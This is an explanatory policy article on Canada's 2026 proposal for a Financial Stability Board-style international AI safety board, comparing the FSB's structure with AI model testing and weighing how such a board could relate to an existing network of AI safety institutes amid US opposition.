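Carney was governor of the Bank of Canada during the 2008 financial crisis, later ran the Bank of England, and chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. He compared AI with banking before he proposed a board. After an American export ban in June 2026 cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he likened dependence on a few AI models to the links between banks that had spread the crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. At that point, he recommended diversifying so that losing one supplier would do less harm.

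The idea of copying the FSB is older than Canada's proposal. In a 2023 article in the magazine Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" that was also modeled on financial authorities.

Giornale di Brescia's *Carney propone organismo globale per la stabilità tecnologica per l'IA* reported on 14 September that Carney had proposed his own version in an interview with Bloomberg. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes him as saying that a board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense".

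Solomon gave the fullest description on 22 September, after talking to his G7 counterparts. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned", meaning they did what they were supposed to do. He had also convened G20 ministers on AI safety the previous Friday. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that when asked a day later whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and to Canada's $150 million investment in the researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

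Other governments have shown interest in the subject, though not clearly in the board. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, offered to work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning, according to CityNews. In November Carney raised AI with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that the Canadian account of the meeting mentions stronger cooperation but no mechanism or timetable.

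On 3 December Solomon said that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly". When reporters asked whether the board was certain or still theoretical, he answered that Canada was working with its allies (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*). The $2 million he announced that day went to the Canadian AI Safety Institute for research on cyber defence. In eleven weeks the Canadian government had become more insistent about the board but had not settled its members, budget or powers.

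### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders meeting in London turned it into the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and broadened its mandate. The FSB adopted a charter that September and revised it in 2012. Its articles of association, which date from January 2013, make it an association under Swiss law (Financial Stability Board, 2025). The forum therefore worked for ten years before the G20 strengthened it, and it took a worldwide crisis for that to happen.

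The FSB's members are public authorities from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, plus four international financial institutions and six bodies that write international standards. The US Treasury, Federal Reserve and Securities and Exchange Commission are all members, and China and Russia belong too. The number of seats a country has in the plenary, the meeting of all members, depends partly on the size of its economy and financial markets.

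The Financial Stability Board's plenary makes every important decision by consensus. Under the board's articles, a decision passes if members have had a proper opportunity to object and none has done so. The *FSB Procedural Guidelines* (2021) recommend at least two in-person plenary meetings a year and allow the secretariat to collect written comments on documents between meetings. Members normally get at least eight weekdays to comment, and the secretariat takes silence to mean that a member has nothing to add. Working groups are normally temporary, with a written mandate and an expiry date.

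The FSB's secretariat is in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The BIS funds the FSB under a renewable multi-year agreement, and members can add voluntary contributions. The secretary general serves a renewable five-year term and, like the rest of the staff, owes a duty to the FSB alone. Members may lend staff, but the charter also calls for enough employees on open-ended contracts to preserve institutional memory.

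The charter of the Financial Stability Board (2012), as amended, creates no legal rights or obligations (Article 23). Under the articles, the FSB's policy decisions do not bind its members, which can leave at any time or recuse themselves from work that conflicts with their own laws or policies. But members make political commitments to implement international financial standards and undergo periodic peer reviews, which use evidence such as published IMF and World Bank assessments of national financial systems. The FSB then reports on how well members have kept these commitments.

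The FSB coordinates national supervisors, who examine individual banks, and the bodies that write their standards. It does not examine banks itself, so a board that evaluated AI models itself, as Solomon described, would be quite different. A closer copy would ask national institutes to test the models. It would agree on what the institutes should look for and check whether they had looked for it.

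### What would carry over to AI testing

The FSB's legal form would suit the Network's members fairly well, because it combines a permanent office with the freedom to leave. Its written procedure would suit technical guidance, because an institute with no objection to a draft could stay silent and the others would not have to wait for ten signatures. Temporary working groups would also make sense in a field that changes so quickly.

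Peer review could be even more useful. A team from two or three institutes could visit another and examine how it chooses tests, checks its graders and records its results. That would give members a reason to trust one another's findings, which mutual recognition would require. The FSB's reviewers can draw on detailed assessments by the IMF and the World Bank, but AI has nothing comparable. The Network's joint testing exercises are probably the closest equivalent.

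The FSB depends most on its members' existing powers when putting standards into effect. A bank supervisor, for example, can order a bank to hold more capital. The FSB plenary brings together central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and senior finance officials, who can agree on a standard and then apply it at home. Outside the EU AI Office, most heads of AI institutes cannot do the same.

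Testing in the United States is also voluntary. President Trump signed an order that lets government agencies evaluate frontier models before release if developers agree, but gives them no power to block the release, according to Realitatea Financiară's *Şeful Băncii Angliei avertizează G20*. An American official on Carney's board could promise to share methods and perhaps some results, but not that a developer would submit a model or delay its release after a bad result.

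The FSB's charter also provides for supervisory colleges, groups in which the supervisors of one multinational bank work together. An AI version might bring together the institutes that test one developer's models. But in a banking college, each supervisor usually has legal authority over the part of the bank in its own country. The British, Japanese and Korean institutes have no such authority over an American developer, so the United States would have far more influence over the college than any other member.

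The FSB's funding would also be hard to copy. The BIS, which funds the board, earns income by providing banking services to central banks, and no institution in AI has both a similar income and a reason to spend it on a board. Canada would have to pay for the office itself, find a host or ask members for dues.

Membership would also be a problem, because nine of the Network's ten members have authorities in the FSB but Kenya does not. FSB members consult other countries through six regional groups, including one for Sub-Saharan Africa, and the FSB's chair can invite the non-members who help lead these groups to a plenary. If Kenya joined an AI board on those terms, it would have less say there than it now has in the Network.

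The FSB is itself working on AI. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August 2026 about the danger that AI-assisted cyberattacks pose to financial markets, and asked for steps to support safe release of models "on a global basis" (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*). The FSB has also drafted advice on how financial firms should adopt AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told an FSB event in July that Federal Reserve and FSB staff hoped to finish the advice in 2026 as an American contribution to the G20 (Bowman, 2026, *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*).

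American regulators are thus willing to work on AI through an international board when the subject is how banks use it. They helped shape the advice, which makes no recommendations to the companies that build the models. Carney's board would deal with those companies' products before release, so the example is only mildly encouraging for Canada.

### The September call and the American reply

A week after Carney's interview, a group of leaders published a broader proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September. It lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Karadeglija's report gives the date as 22 September, but the Finnish president's office had posted the text the day before.

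The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models crossed certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds.

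Five of the Network's members were among the first signatories: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The other five, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Korea, did not sign, and they include both of the countries that have led the Network. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said safeguards need international cooperation because the risks of AI cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The call mentions neither the Network nor Canada's board, so the new institution could be a larger form of either, or something else.

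Trump attacked a "globalist scheme" to control AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. The next day, his science adviser, Kratsios, told the UN that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI with new structures of global governance, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report. The account also notes that the countries pushing hardest for global rules mostly use AI made elsewhere, and that many analysts expect little of a standards body without American and Chinese support.

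The US administration has accepted other kinds of cooperation. American and Chinese officials agreed on 20 September to hold further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times, and six American companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures later that month. The administration appears to object mainly to new institutions with authority over AI, which is a bigger obstacle for Carney's board than for the Network.

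The scientists who called in October for an international body on containment and security incidents thought voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and to adopt strict containment standards immediately while governments negotiated. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had reportedly said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. There was some doubt even within the European Commission, whose president had signed the September call, about how many new rules and institutions Europe needed.

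The scientists' proposed body would deal with confining models, while the Network's guides deal with testing them, so it would overlap less with the Network than Carney's board would.

### The Paris Declaration

Governments and companies convened by French president Emmanuel Macron on 9 November signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The declaration names the Network among the existing networks that can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. Canada signed it while promoting its own board, which suggests that Ottawa does not expect the board to take over the Network's technical work.

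In a separate section on incident reporting and early warning, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". This weak promise concerns how governments and companies would warn one another about serious incidents. Supporters of Canada's board could use the clause to open negotiations, but the declaration does not commit anyone to creating a board or giving the Network a secretariat.

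Nine countries and nine companies first signed the Paris Declaration. Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site, counts seven companies, but the Dutch government lists nine. Four of the countries, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, belong to the Network. The declaration remained open to others, so the list may grow. Going by the first signatories of each, Canada is the only Network member that signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration, while the United States and Korea signed neither.

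American companies did sign in Paris, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list. The developers that signed agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That wording does not require a company to give any institute access that it does not already have.

Another commitment could affect the Network sooner. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could include testing protocols, tools and results. In February 2026, the Network's members still disagreed about how flexible a reporting template should be. Four of them have now promised a common format with companies and countries outside the Network. If they design it without the other six, the institutes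 may have to report the same test in two ways.

The declaration does not assign the repository to anyone. A small Network secretariat could maintain it, since most of the work would be collecting files, checking that each was complete and recording changes. The four members could propose this without waiting for Carney's board.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more technical exchange on assessing risk but stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews. Her position fits the Network as it is and would also fit an FSB-style board whose members could recuse themselves. Japan would find it harder to accept a board that expected all members to follow the same rules on releasing models.

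### Britain's year at the G20

The United Kingdom will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting he would make AI a priority in the group's discussions and draw on the British institute's expertise. He also mentioned international standards and using AI to treat cancer and dementia. Libnanews reports no plan for a new institution.

The G20 would be an obvious place to found Carney's board, because its 2009 London summit strengthened the FSB. At the time, governments agreed that the financial crisis required joint action, and most already had regulators with power over the firms concerned. In 2027 Britain would need the United States to agree, since the G20's leaders act by consensus. Kenya and Singapore belong to the Network but not to the G20, so they could take part only as guests when the Network helped found its partner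 there.

A coalition could instead set up the board without Washington. Many of the September signatories might join, along with France and Japan. The board could review institutes, share incident reports and test open models that anyone can download. American developers might agree to work with it, as three of them did in Paris, but a White House request like the one that interrupted British testing in September could end their cooperation.

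### Three outcomes for the Network

The demands on the United States differ a great deal from one outcome to the next.

| Outcome | What the United States would have to do | Main risk for the Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical arm of the board | Join the board, or let its own centre contribute to work for a body it rejects | The American centre leaves, or blocks the arrangement |
| Shared secretariat | Accept an office that also serves a board it may not join | Staff spend their time on the board's business |
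| Separate existence | Nothing new | Members move their money and experts to the board |

If the Network became the board's technical arm, it would write test methods and perhaps carry out evaluations at the board's request. The FSB model partly suggests this arrangement. The bodies that write banking and accounting standards are members of the FSB and report to it on their work, but its charter protects their independence in setting standards. The Network could likewise have a seat on Carney's board and keep its own members and rules.

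For the United States, this would be the most demanding outcome. If it joined the board, it would accept the kind of new global structure that Kratsios rejected, but if it stayed out, its centre would help write methods for a board in which it had no say. The FSB's recusal rule would ease the second problem, because the American centre could skip any project that the board had requested. That might be enough while the board only coordinated institutes, but probably not if it began to judge whether American models were ready for release.

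A shared secretariat would need less from Washington, which would only have to tolerate the arrangement, much as it might accept an office at the OECD. One office could arrange meetings and keep records for both bodies, while each kept its own members and chair and made its own decisions. The BIS does something similar in Basel, where it houses the secretariats of the FSB and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

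But American officials would want to know whom the staff answered to and who could read their files. If the same three people worked for both bodies, an American draft sent to the Network could end up in front of a board the United States had refused to join. It would help to keep separate files, have at least one employee who worked only for the Network, and bar the board's chair from giving instructions to the Network's staff. These protections would require more people, which would reduce the saving from sharing the office.

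A board separate from the Network would require nothing of the United States and could begin immediately. The United States has remained a member of the Network partly because the Network is loose and membership requires little. Ministers would also be more likely to attend the board and fund its requests. But the board would duplicate the Network's work if it also dealt with model evaluation, much as the Global Partnership on AI duplicated the OECD's work before the two merged.

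For now, the most realistic outcome is two separate bodies with one link between them. If Canada persuades enough governments to create the board, those that belong to both could ask the Network for methods and leave the American centre free to abstain. They should settle that arrangement before the board hires its own evaluators, who would have a reason to do the work themselves. A shared office could follow once the board had members and a budget. The Network should not become a formal arm of the board until the United States joins the board or makes clear that it does not mind.
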